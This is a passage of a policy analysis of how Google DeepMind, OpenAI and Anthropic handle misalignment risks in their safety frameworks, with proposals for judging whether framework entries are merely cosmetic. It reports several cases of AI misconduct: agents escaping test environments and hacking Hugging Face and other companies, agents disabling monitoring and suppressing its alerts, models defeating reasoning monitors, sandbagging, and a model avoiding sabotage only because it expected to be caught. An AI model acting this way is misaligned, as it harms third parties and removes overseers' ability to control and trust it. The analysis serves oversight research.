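- publish the results, including bad ones, so that outsiders can see how close its models are
- add duties to the tier before its models reach the level described there

Timing is the hardest part of early warning, because duties added after a model has passed the level come too late to serve as a warning. Even if Google DeepMind always added them in time, that wouldn't prove it had planned to do so from the start, since an accident or a new law could have led it to take the same steps.

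### Version 2.0: a monitor and a plan for safety cases

In February 2025, Google DeepMind proposed an automated monitor for its first level of instrumental reasoning, and promised only research for the second, where monitoring is no longer enough. The company also sketched a safety case that a developer could base on one of two claims. The developer could claim that the model hadn't reached the first level, so it couldn't substantially undermine human control. Or it could claim that monitoring would catch malicious behaviour, and support this with a "control evaluation", a red-teaming exercise that checks whether the safeguards are good enough. If neither claim held, the model would count as having reached the second level.

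This plan required the safety case to hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control", so a developer couldn't rely on the model being well behaved.

But Google DeepMind described this only as the approach it expected to take, and wrote that developers "should" follow it. If a model posed risks that the available safeguards couldn't handle, the company might pause the model's release or further development, but it didn't promise to. It also warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar protocols.

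### Version 3.0: levels for illustration

An early warning should get firmer as the evidence improves, but Google DeepMind weakened its warning in version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025. The new version called the monitor "one possible mitigation" that "may be applied" in high-stakes internal deployments, and it dropped the passage on safety cases and control evaluations for misalignment. It described the levels as "for illustration only" and recommended no security measures for models that reached them. It also left misalignment off its list of the domains where severe risks were most likely to arise.

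The most important omission from the misalignment levels was risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which the company treats a model's remaining risk as low enough to proceed. For a model at the cyber level, these criteria included safeguards that had reduced the risk of severe harm to an appropriate level. If a model had reached the second misalignment level, where monitoring no longer works, the framework wouldn't have required the company to do anything before releasing it.

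Version 3.0 did more about misalignment in its section on ML R&D, Google DeepMind's term for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0, the ML R&D thresholds covered only misuse, and the safety-case review applied only to general public releases. In version 3.0, the company noted that such models might also be better able to undermine human control, and it extended the review to large-scale internal deployments. Part of the misalignment risk therefore came under strict duties, even though the levels written specifically for misalignment lost the few duties they had.

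### Version 3.1: the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL

In April 2026, Google DeepMind turned the first level into the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level (TCL). A model reaches it when its instrumental reasoning gives it enough situational awareness and stealth that, without additional safeguards, the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Situational awareness means the ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting. Stealth means the ability to get around basic oversight. The definition is almost word for word the one in the two earlier versions, but a model that reaches the level now triggers several duties:

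1. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google DeepMind tests how close the model is to the TCL.
2. If the model has reached the TCL, the company carries out periodic residual risk assessments, which estimate how much risk remains with the safeguards in place. These have to cover high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research.
3. If the remaining risk from internal use is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards. Its example is monitoring the model's written reasoning.
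4. An internal governance body has to accept the remaining risk before any external release or high-risk internal deployment.

The biggest gain is the review of internal deployment, which addresses METR's warning that a model could do harm before release. The level is still vague, but it compares well with OpenAI's entry for long-range autonomy, which has neither a threshold nor a review.

A TCL carries lighter duties than a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Google DeepMind doesn't have to write a safety case. It doesn't set an alert threshold below the TCL, so it has no formal signal that a model is about to reach one. It recommends no particular security level for the model's weights and can decide that its existing security is adequate.

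Google DeepMind aims to inform governments only about models that reach a CCL and pose an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. The old misalignment levels were nominally CCLs, so this clause formally covered them until the company relabelled the first one as a TCL. The loss is small because the company only "aims" to share the information and SB 53 already requires reports on internal risks.

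The timing of the tests leaves a larger gap, because Google DeepMind commits to a full assessment before a model's first external release but sets no similar deadline for internal use. Staff could therefore use a model for high-risk work before anyone had checked whether it had reached the TCL. The company writes that it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate". This may close the gap in practice, but the wording leaves the timing to the company.

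The company can accept the risk if it finds that its safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level, or if it judges that the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. In the second case, it needs no additional safeguards.

There is a reasonable case for the second route, since a model that could deceive its overseers but has no inclination to do so poses little risk, and strong controls on every such model would take time and computing power. But Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that tendencies are hard to measure in a model that often suspects it is being tested. The TCL applies only to models with a good deal of situational awareness, so Google DeepMind would be using evidence about tendencies where it is least reliable. The plan in version 2.0 avoided this problem by assuming that the model was hostile.

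| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the first level | CCL in an exploratory section | Exploratory CCL, for illustration only | TCL |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning | Proposed for high-stakes deployments | "May be applied" in high-stakes internal deployments | An example of what the company adds if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
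| Argument for safety | Safety case expected in future | None | Residual risk assessment |
| Review before deployment | Expected in future | None | Before external and high-risk internal deployment |
| Second level | Research promised | Research promised | No longer in the framework |

### What became of the second level

Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 doesn't appear in version 3.1. In its notes on the revision, Google DeepMind says it merged the exploratory misalignment domain into a combined domain with ML R&D, but doesn't mention dropping a level. It now treats the TCL as the baseline above which misalignment risks may begin, and uses the two ML R&D CCLs to mark where they could become severe.

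A model reaches the first of these CCLs if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the second if it can replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities at a similar cost. A model that could get past every monitor but was mediocre at AI research would have reached the old second level, but it wouldn't reach either of the new ones.

Google DeepMind could reply that such a model would still be subject to the TCL, and that its residual risk assessment can consider how likely the model is to get around the safeguards. It could also argue that a model does the most damage when the company trusts it with important research, so the ML R&D levels cover the cases that matter most. Both replies have some force. But unlike the old framework, Version 3.1 does not specify the point at which monitoring stops being enough, and it does not include the company's earlier public commitment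 to research what to do then.

The text alone therefore gives mixed support for reading the exploratory levels as early warnings. Google DeepMind added real duties to the lower level after 14 months, although it weakened the level along the way. It removed the higher level, which described the more dangerous model, without ever attaching a safeguard to it.

### Harmful manipulation: exploratory, with duties

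Google DeepMind also labels its harmful manipulation level "exploratory", but the label has much less effect here. The company says research on this risk is at an early stage and that it may substantially change the threshold.

In the meantime, the company follows the same process as for cyberattacks. It develops safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and closing the accounts of people who misuse it, and tests how well they work. The criteria in the safety-case review are as flexible as those for other kinds of misuse. For example, the company can count in a model's favour that a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards.

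For manipulation, which is an exploratory category, Google DeepMind's framework also recommends a security level for the model's weights. This was roughly level 2 on RAND's scale in version 3.0 and is "2+" in version 3.1. The new level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers without state backing, through measures such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. Google DeepMind decided against going higher because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself in other ways. Version 3.1 also raised the level for CBRN and cyber, so Google DeepMind is treating manipulation much like the risks that have no exploratory label.

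In version 3.0, reaching the manipulation level had consequences, but reaching a misalignment level did not. One likely reason is that the company could apply its existing misuse safeguards to manipulation but was still researching how to handle a model that its monitors couldn't contain.

The harmful manipulation entry had almost all of its duties from the start, so it provides little evidence about whether exploratory entries gain duties over time. It does show that a reader can't infer an entry's duties from its label.

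### The tests behind the tier

Google DeepMind introduced the misalignment levels in 2025, and its researchers built tests for them the same year. They wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and ran them on seven models: three from the Gemini 2.5 family, two from OpenAI, and one each from Anthropic and DeepSeek.

The models passed two of the five stealth tests and three of the eleven situational awareness tests. The researchers expected models to pass most of both sets of tests before becoming capable of scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with their developers' intentions. They concluded that current models didn't pose a severe risk of this kind. This is the first argument from the version 2.0 plan, that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, now supported by test results.

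The Future of Life Institute (2025), in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, noted that Google DeepMind had open-sourced its tests, though the Institute counted only seven for situational awareness. Outside researchers have since examined the company's safety argument and developed counterarguments, which would have been much harder if the tests had stayed private.

The expectation that a dangerous model would pass most of the tests also gives outsiders a rough standard for judging the company's decisions. OpenAI had no similar standard for long-range autonomy when it decided that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that capability. But Google DeepMind didn't write this standard into version 3.1, so it could still decide that a model passing most of the tests hadn't reached the TCL, or that a model passing few of them had.

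The institute pointed out that the tests measure what models can do, not what they tend to do, so the results can't support a judgement that a model is very unlikely to misbehave. A model could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, which would make it look less stealthy and less aware than it is.

### Gemini safety reports before Argon

Google was slower to publish safety results for its own products. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report in late March 2025, seven weeks after it published version 2.0 of the framework. According to Fortune (2025), critics accused Google of breaking commitments it had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

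Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025, updated in May) that it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, and that the next would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. People could therefore use a preview model for weeks or months before they could read the full results.

Google later became more systematic and published a separate report on how it had applied version 3.0 of the framework to Gemini 3 Pro. The report covered the four full risk domains and included misalignment as an exploratory approach. But version 3.0 had no acceptance criteria for misalignment, so the framework didn't tie any misalignment result to a decision about release. Google DeepMind now promises "full results from our evaluations and mitigation plans" in its safety reports.

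### Did Gemini 4 Argon reach the TCL?

Gemini 4 Argon was the first serious test of the TCL. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has a section on the TCL in its chapter on loss of control. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google reported a significant step up from earlier Gemini models in the areas its framework covers. It said it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds: the cyberattack CCL, the CBRN CCL (where its concern was biological information), and the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. It did not list harmful manipulation.

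This summary doesn't say that Argon reached the TCL. The word "approaching" matters because the TCL is defined by what Google DeepMind can't rule out. If the company couldn't rule out that Argon had reached the TCL, it also couldn't rule out Argon undermining human control, so Argon would more or less have reached the TCL by definition. If the company could rule that out, but not that Argon was getting close, it could still say that the model was below the TCL.

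A model that comes close to either of the two CCLs can trigger an alert threshold, after which the company has to assess it further and prepare a response plan. The TCL has no alert threshold, and the company's duties under it start only when a model has reached it. On a literal reading of the summary, the framework may not have required any extra safeguards against misalignment for Argon.

Google still built a platform for monitoring its AI agents and responding to problems. The monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and alert a dedicated response team. Google considers monitoring reasoning one of its most effective techniques, and it avoids training the model against the monitors because that could teach the model to hide its reasoning. It also checks its training environments for weaknesses.

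The company also assessed the model much more broadly than the TCL alone would require, adding overall assessments of loss of control, of how far it had automated its own AI research, and of Argon's alignment tendencies. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. That suggests Argon was still short of the ML R&D CCLs, which now have to mark the point where misalignment risk becomes severe. Google also included a section on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in the CBRN assessment, although its framework has no entry for it.

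Google's report has separate sections on independent outside testing for CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation. It has no such section for the loss-of-control thresholds, although it discusses outside testing in general. Outside assessment would be most useful for the TCL, because the company has so much discretion over whether a model has reached it.

Mowshowitz welcomed the 217-page report but found it frustrating because it often gave scores without enough context to interpret them. He also thought Google sometimes picked an older model for comparison to make Argon look better. He argued that overall assessments, which companies were increasingly using, work if a company has a strong safety culture and fail completely if it doesn't. He thought the major companies' decisions had been reasonable so far, but that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

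### How much of the response was due to the TCL?

The Argon results fit the early-warning interpretation quite well. In February 2025, Google DeepMind proposed monitoring a model's reasoning. It built tests that year, attached duties to the level in April 2026, and was monitoring Argon's reasoning by October 2026. The duties were in place about six months before the company reported that a model might be getting close to the level.

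But Google would have had good reason to monitor Argon closely even if it had never written the TCL. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* (2026) cites a September Wall Street Journal report that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies. OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face. The Gemini incident suggests that the warning came later than the six months imply, since some models were already acting outside their limits. Breaking out of a test environment isn't the same as evading oversight, though, so those models may have been well below the TCL.

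Google also restricted access to Argon at first. It planned to release the model widely only after testing with US government agencies and a small group of trusted partners, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* (2026). Engadget reported that the early users came from Google's Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners access to its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. The restrictions therefore probably had more to do with the cyber threshold than the TCL.

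The TCL's most distinctive duty is the review before high-risk internal use, about which outsiders have very little information. Google was already using Argon to make large changes to its own code and to save memory across its data centres. These uses may or may not count as high-risk under the framework, whose examples are security infrastructure and AI research. If they do, and if Argon had reached the TCL, a governance body had to accept the risk first. Google doesn't have to publish that decision.

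Mowshowitz's summary also bears on the question that the old second level would have settled. Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but he reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although this makes it worse at hard tasks. The drop in performance is reassuring, since a model would most need to think openly on the hardest tasks. He also found that Argon was much more likely than earlier models to recognise when it was being tested. In one case, it decided against sabotage because it didn't want to become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper.

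If a model behaves well because it expects researchers to catch any misbehavior, its good behavior is little evidence of how it would act if it expected to go undetected. This weakens any claim that Argon is "very unlikely" to have dangerous tendencies, which is one of the two ways to pass the TCL's review. Under version 2.0, Google DeepMind would have had to ask whether monitoring was still adequate for Argon, and the model would have been placed at the second level if it was not. Under version 3.1, this weakness is one of several factors in an internal assessment, and the company decides how much weight to give it.

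## Whether immature measurement justifies a tier without safeguards

Google DeepMind never attached a safeguard to its second misalignment level, apparently because it was still researching what would work against a model that could get past its monitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have explained the gaps in their own lower tiers in much the same way. None of the three has set out the reasoning in full, but it goes roughly like this:

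1. A safeguard needs a threshold, or the company won't know which models to apply it to.
2. A threshold needs a valid test, or the company won't know which models have reached it.
3. Nobody has a valid test for these risks yet.
4. The company should therefore do the research first and set the safeguards later.

The conclusion also depends on the unlisted assumption that nothing too serious will happen while the research is under way.

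### The case for waiting

If dangerous models are rare, a threshold with a poor test will mostly catch harmless ones. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 models could copy themselves and keep running without help, and a crude test flags 90% of them along with 20% of the harmless ones. The test would flag 18 dangerous models and 196 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be real. If the company halted development after each alarm, it would lose a lot of work for each danger it avoided. Its staff would also get used to false alarms and might dismiss real ones.

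A company can find it hard to withdraw a rule it wrote too early. Anthropic replaced its 2023 replication threshold after a year, and critics treated the change as a retreat, although the early tests may well have been poor evidence of danger. Google DeepMind dropped its Autonomy level before it had decided which safeguards the level required. Criticism of such changes gives companies a reason to write fewer rules and to wait until they are fairly sure of them.

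Strict safeguards can also delay safety research. When OpenAI tightened security in its research environments in August 2026, a significant number of Astra workloads had to stop until engineers moved them to the new system. OpenAI prioritized moving its safety and alignment work, which suggests that some of that work had stopped too. Safety research produces better tests, so a company that imposes every safeguard it can think of may take longer to learn which ones it needs.

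### What a company can do with a poor test

How much false alarms matter depends on what the company does when it gets one. In the same example, suppose that a dangerous model would cause $200 billion of damage, which is about the least that OpenAI counts as severe economic harm. Halting the model costs the company $20 billion and prevents all of the damage, while closer monitoring costs $50 million and prevents half of it. A safeguard is worth its cost if:

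probability that the model is dangerous × share of the damage prevented × damage > cost of the safeguard

Halting a model is justified only if its chance of being dangerous is above 10%. A model that the test flags has an 8.4% chance, so the company would be wrong to halt every flagged model. Monitoring is justified if the chance is above 0.05%. Even an untested model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, so the company should monitor all 1,000 models without waiting for a test.

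The figures are illustrative, and a real company would have to guess most of them. But the two break-even points are 200 times apart, so the guesses could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion about monitoring. A company with a poor test therefore has good reason to delay expensive safeguards, but only a weak reason to delay cheap ones.

This kind of calculation is easy to abuse, because a large enough imagined harm will justify almost any precaution against almost any risk. Companies should therefore use it only for risks where they can explain how the harm would happen, and only for measures they can undo. In April 2025, OpenAI could explain how long-range autonomy would cause harm, and gave a cyberattack as its example.

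### When a company cannot rule a risk out

OpenAI has often treated uncertainty as a reason to add safeguards. In July 2025 it classed ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex. In August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. In its Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

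To decide which models need safeguards, a company needs a much weaker test than the argument for waiting until measurement improves implies. The test only has to show that some models fall well short of the threshold, as OpenAI's cybersecurity tests do. If the test is too easy, the company gets more false alarms and spends money on safeguards it didn't need, but it doesn't miss a dangerous model.

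OpenAI could reply that the precaution worked in biology because the company already had a threshold and knew which safeguards to add. OpenAI did have to define High before it could treat ChatGPT agent as High, but a company can define a threshold in words before it has a test for it. Google DeepMind described its Autonomy level in a sentence, and in 2023 OpenAI itself had a description of a replicating model, which it later removed from its thresholds.

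Choosing which safeguards to apply is harder. Refusal training and account bans do a lot against a person who wants a weapon but very little against a model that acts by itself. To guard against an autonomous model, a company would need to isolate it, monitor it and limit what it can access. These are ordinary measures, and a company can apply them without knowing exactly how autonomous the model is.

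### Less protection for risks that nobody understands

OpenAI will only track a risk if it can build tests that closely follow the potential for harm. If two risks are equally dangerous but only one is easy to test for, that one gets safeguards and the other gets a research programme. This is backwards in one respect, because a company that can measure a risk well will see it growing and have time to respond, so it needs a default safeguard less than a company that can't measure the risk at all.

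A defender of the rule could say that it only decides which risks get thresholds, and that research is the right response to the others. This argument is most convincing for nuclear weapons, where outsiders can't legally see much of the relevant information, and least convincing for autonomous replication, because the UK AI Security Institute published a structured set of tests for that risk in the same month that OpenAI demoted it.

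Sandbagging is a special case because it also undermines the tests for risks that OpenAI thinks it can measure. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do in real use. This is sensible, but a lower bound can't show that a model lacks a capability. If a student who might be failing on purpose gets 40 questions out of 100 right, the examiner knows only that the student can answer at least those 40.

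OpenAI adds safety margins to account for the gap between what a model shows in tests and what it can do. A margin works if the company can roughly estimate that gap, for instance because testers usually gain a few points by giving the model better tools. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, could make the gap any size. Astra can underperform when instructed to, in ways that OpenAI's monitors would probably miss, so the company has little basis for choosing a margin for it. The immaturity of sandbagging tests is therefore a reason for more caution in the Tracked Categories.

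Taken to its limit, this would put every new model above every threshold, which would make the thresholds useless. Companies need evidence that doesn't depend on the model trying its best, such as evidence from its training or its internal activity. OpenAI took a step towards getting some in November 2026, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to check four claims:

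- Training did not reward models for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Goodfire will analyse the models' internals. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but objected that they had less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

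### Cyber operations in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic used the same reasoning in October 2024 when it listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation. The entry required consultation, tests and records, but it could not have forced Anthropic to delay a launch. The company could test a model after release, and a bad result would not have triggered any particular safeguard.

Anthropic's other reason, that defenders need the same skills as attackers, had little to do with measurement. It does distinguish this risk from biological weapons, where few people have a legitimate need for the dangerous help. But it is an argument for deciding who gets the capability, as Google does with its Fairwind Program.

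The other two companies had thresholds for cyberattack while Anthropic was still investigating, which weakens the claim that cyber tests were too immature for a threshold. Nothing suggests that either company had much better tests. OpenAI admitted the weaknesses of its cyber tests when it used them to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

Anthropic removed its cyberattack entry without ever making it a threshold, probably in February 2026, the month OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still has no threshold for cyberattack. Anthropic may still handle cyber risk carefully, since it can discuss the subject in its Risk Reports and restrict a model without a rule requiring it. But the policy never included a cyber result that would have required the company to hold a model back, and the investigation meant to settle the question ended without a public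 answer in the policy.

### The Hugging Face attack

The assumption that little will go wrong during the research proved false in July 2026. Agents running on experimental models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, describes hundreds of agents working together in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

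OpenAI's description of the attack, quoted in the L.A. Times, closely matches two of its Research Categories. OpenAI called the attack evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", and it had used a cyberattack without human direction as its example when defining long-range autonomy. It also concluded that agents could work around technical controls and collaborate through unapproved channels. This fits the category for undermining safeguards, although OpenAI had written its examples there mostly with deception and sabotage in mind.

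The attack fits the autonomous replication category much less closely. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents had been misusing other people's computing resources in the weeks before the attack, which is one part of that category, but it doesn't allege that any model copied itself. OpenAI had also excluded replication that depends on hacking. The attack doesn't seem to have involved sandbagging or nuclear threats.

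Beforehand, the research tier required OpenAI to research both risks, but not to test these particular models for either, isolate them or monitor them. OpenAI had also written that it might require a safeguards case that held up against any undermining behaviour it had "discovered". The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped the test environment. If the state can prove that, OpenAI may have made the kind of discovery the entry describes. Even then, the safeguards case was listed only as a "potential" response.

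The strict tier might not have required much more of OpenAI. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's misalignment safeguards apply to large-scale internal deployment, and a test run arguably isn't deployment. OpenAI must have safeguards during development only for a Critical model, and it first said Astra might be Critical in August, after the attack. Even if OpenAI had made long-range autonomy a Tracked Category with similar duties, those duties might not have covered this test. So it is unfair to blame the attack on the research tier alone.

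The attack does undermine the plan of doing research first and adding safeguards later, because it happened during the research. The state complains that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections when it experiments with its models. Removing refusals is standard practice and often necessary, but it makes testing one of the most dangerous things a developer does with a model. A company therefore needs isolation and monitoring in place before it starts measuring, and can't wait for the results to decide whether to add them.

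The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has not described every incident to the state, and some may have been trivial. But if the figure is roughly right, dangerous behaviour is common enough in testing to weaken the worry that most alarms would be false.

### The rules that followed

Before the attack, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on its staff's use of frontier models and on its main reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards), which it considered its riskiest work. On 18 August OpenAI made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

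Detectors check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

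The computing overhead of roughly 20% is large, but a false alarm under this rule takes a few people half an hour of work, or causes a pause while they settle the question. That burden is much closer to that of the light safeguard in the earlier example than to that of halting a model's development.

The trigger is also crude, since it depends only on whether a model is at least as capable as Sol and whether it is using tools. OpenAI needed no threshold or test for long-range autonomy to write it, and could have written a similar rule in April 2025 naming a different model.

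OpenAI could have extended a simpler monitor than its current one to its tests before the attack. It was already monitoring its coding agents months earlier, and Google DeepMind had proposed an automated monitor for its models' reasoning in February 2025. A defender could say that OpenAI only knew what to monitor for once it had seen an attack, and that the detectors took time to build. This is probably true of the current system.

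OpenAI later replayed the records of the July attack through the new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an attack it already knew about, so the result may overstate how well the system works.

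An incident in September is better evidence because nobody had planned it. A model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

Monitoring has limits too. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that in October OpenAI reported that agents in internal use could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A month later the company published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If a monitor works on today's models, there is reason to add it now, but research on how models undermine safeguards is still needed.

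By November, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI had gone further by requiring an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent. A central system called Control Room can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks frontier research models until it works again. OpenAI also decided to train frontier models without live internet access.

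### Where the risks stand in December 2026

OpenAI described these measures in blog posts and has not yet put them in its Preparedness Framework. The rewrite it announced in August is meant to cover safeguards across training and deployment. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was working on a framework to codify this.

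OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. Its *Safety* news page lists no such document between 7 October and 9 November. The "rulebook" that OpenAI rewrote in October, covered in NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models*, was the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The April 2025 text and its five Research Categories therefore still seem to apply, nearly 20 months after OpenAI called the framework a "living document" in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

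It is also unclear who is doing the research that the tier promises. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times story that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

The Frontier Governance Framework comes closest to giving these risks thresholds. OpenAI sets out three tiers for loss of control, based on how autonomous a model is and how well it can deceive and evade oversight:

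- At Tier 1, a model completes multi-step tasks less well than an expert, and may subtly underperform if someone tells it to.
- At Tier 2, it roughly matches an expert on long, complex work and can reliably avoid detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning.
- At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts, works alone for long periods, and can evade human control in ways that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out.

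OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. It wrote them 13 months after judging its threat models for autonomy too immature for thresholds. The main reason was probably legal, since OpenAI wrote the document partly to meet the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which names loss of control as a risk developers must assess. The tiers show that OpenAI could describe levels of these risks in words when it had to.

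The document also sets a lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. It counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. But no loss-of-control tier requires a specific safeguard, so if testers put a model at Tier 2, OpenAI would not automatically have to do anything it didn't do at Tier 1.

OpenAI published the document about six weeks before the July attack. Its processes apply to models that OpenAI has released, and only "in some cases" to internal models that might get around oversight. That scope is narrower than the attack would call for, because the agents involved were running on experimental models that nobody outside the company could use.

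| Research Category | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Measures that OpenAI announced from August to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Exploratory loss-of-control tiers, up to a model that works alone for long periods | Mandatory monitoring when capable models use tools in training and tests; a safety case for each agent task |
| Undermining safeguards | The same tiers, with evasion of monitors from Tier 2 | Monitors look for attempts to defeat safeguards; Apollo Research to assess subversion |
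| Sandbagging | An example at Tier 1, when someone instructs the model to underperform | Training models to be more honest about their capabilities |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | An example at Tier 3, in which the model acquires resources despite countermeasures | Frontier training without live internet access |
| Nuclear and radiological | Part of the CBRN category, but Tiers 2 and 3 describe only biological and chemical threats | None specific to this risk |

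In late November, OpenAI proposed shared industry standards that would require developers to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the company thinks the criteria for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. This is close to the subject of OpenAI's research entry on undermining safeguards.

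OpenAI wants to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and partly on other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains models make by reasoning step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published.

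The proposal is not binding, and OpenAI left open how to enforce it. But it would tie safeguards to thresholds that depend on a measure with known flaws, whereas OpenAI justified the Research Categories by arguing that a company should wait for a better measure.

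## Cosmetic coverage and how to test for it

An entry in a safety framework is cosmetic if it earns the developer credit for addressing a risk but changes none of the developer's decisions, including what to research, test, train, and release. This can be true even if the company sincerely believes that the risk is too poorly understood for rules. A weak entry isn't cosmetic if it leads the company to build a sandbagging test it would otherwise have skipped, or if nobody gives the company credit for it.

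The definition leaves out motive. Suppose a safety team persuades its managers to add an entry on sandbagging, and everyone involved is sincere. The press office mentions the entry and a rating organisation awards a few points for it, but managers then move the team to a product launch and nobody builds the test. The entry is cosmetic, although nobody meant to mislead anyone. An entry that a manager added purely for show would not be cosmetic if staff later used it to argue for holding back a model.

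The case for reading the lower tiers this way has three premises:

1. It costs a developer very little to name a risk in a lower tier.
2. Observers give the developer credit for naming it.
3. The developer then makes the same decisions as it would have made without the entry.

If all three are true, a developer gains by adding entries whether or not it plans to act on them. The argument is about incentives, so it can't show why a particular company wrote a particular entry.

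### What it costs to name a risk

A promise is informative when making it would hurt a developer that didn't mean it. Economists call this costly signalling. Buyers can learn more about a washing machine from a ten-year warranty than from the slogan "built to last", which costs the same to print on any machine and so tells them nothing. A company that makes bad machines would have to pay for a lot of repairs under the warranty.

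Suppose two developers are considering whether to promise not to release a model that can copy itself until they have certain safeguards. One would hold the model back anyway, so it gives up little by promising. If the other promised, it would have to choose between losing months of sales and publicly breaking its word, so it has a reason not to promise.

A promise to study replication costs a sincere developer more than an insincere one, because the sincere developer pays for researchers and computing while the insincere one only writes a paragraph. If both get the same credit, the promise doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

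There appears to be no public figure for what a sincere developer spends on a research tier. OpenAI hasn't committed a specific number of staff or amount of computing to its Research Categories. Ten researchers, at roughly $1 million a year each including computing, would cost $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google.

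Outside graders have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on their safety practices, mainly from public information. The institute admitted that this made it difficult to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

The effect on release dates is clearer. No result in OpenAI's research tier obliges the company to delay a release. By contrast, the monitoring that OpenAI made mandatory in August 2026 takes roughly 20% more computing power, which is a lot to use on a cosmetic measure.

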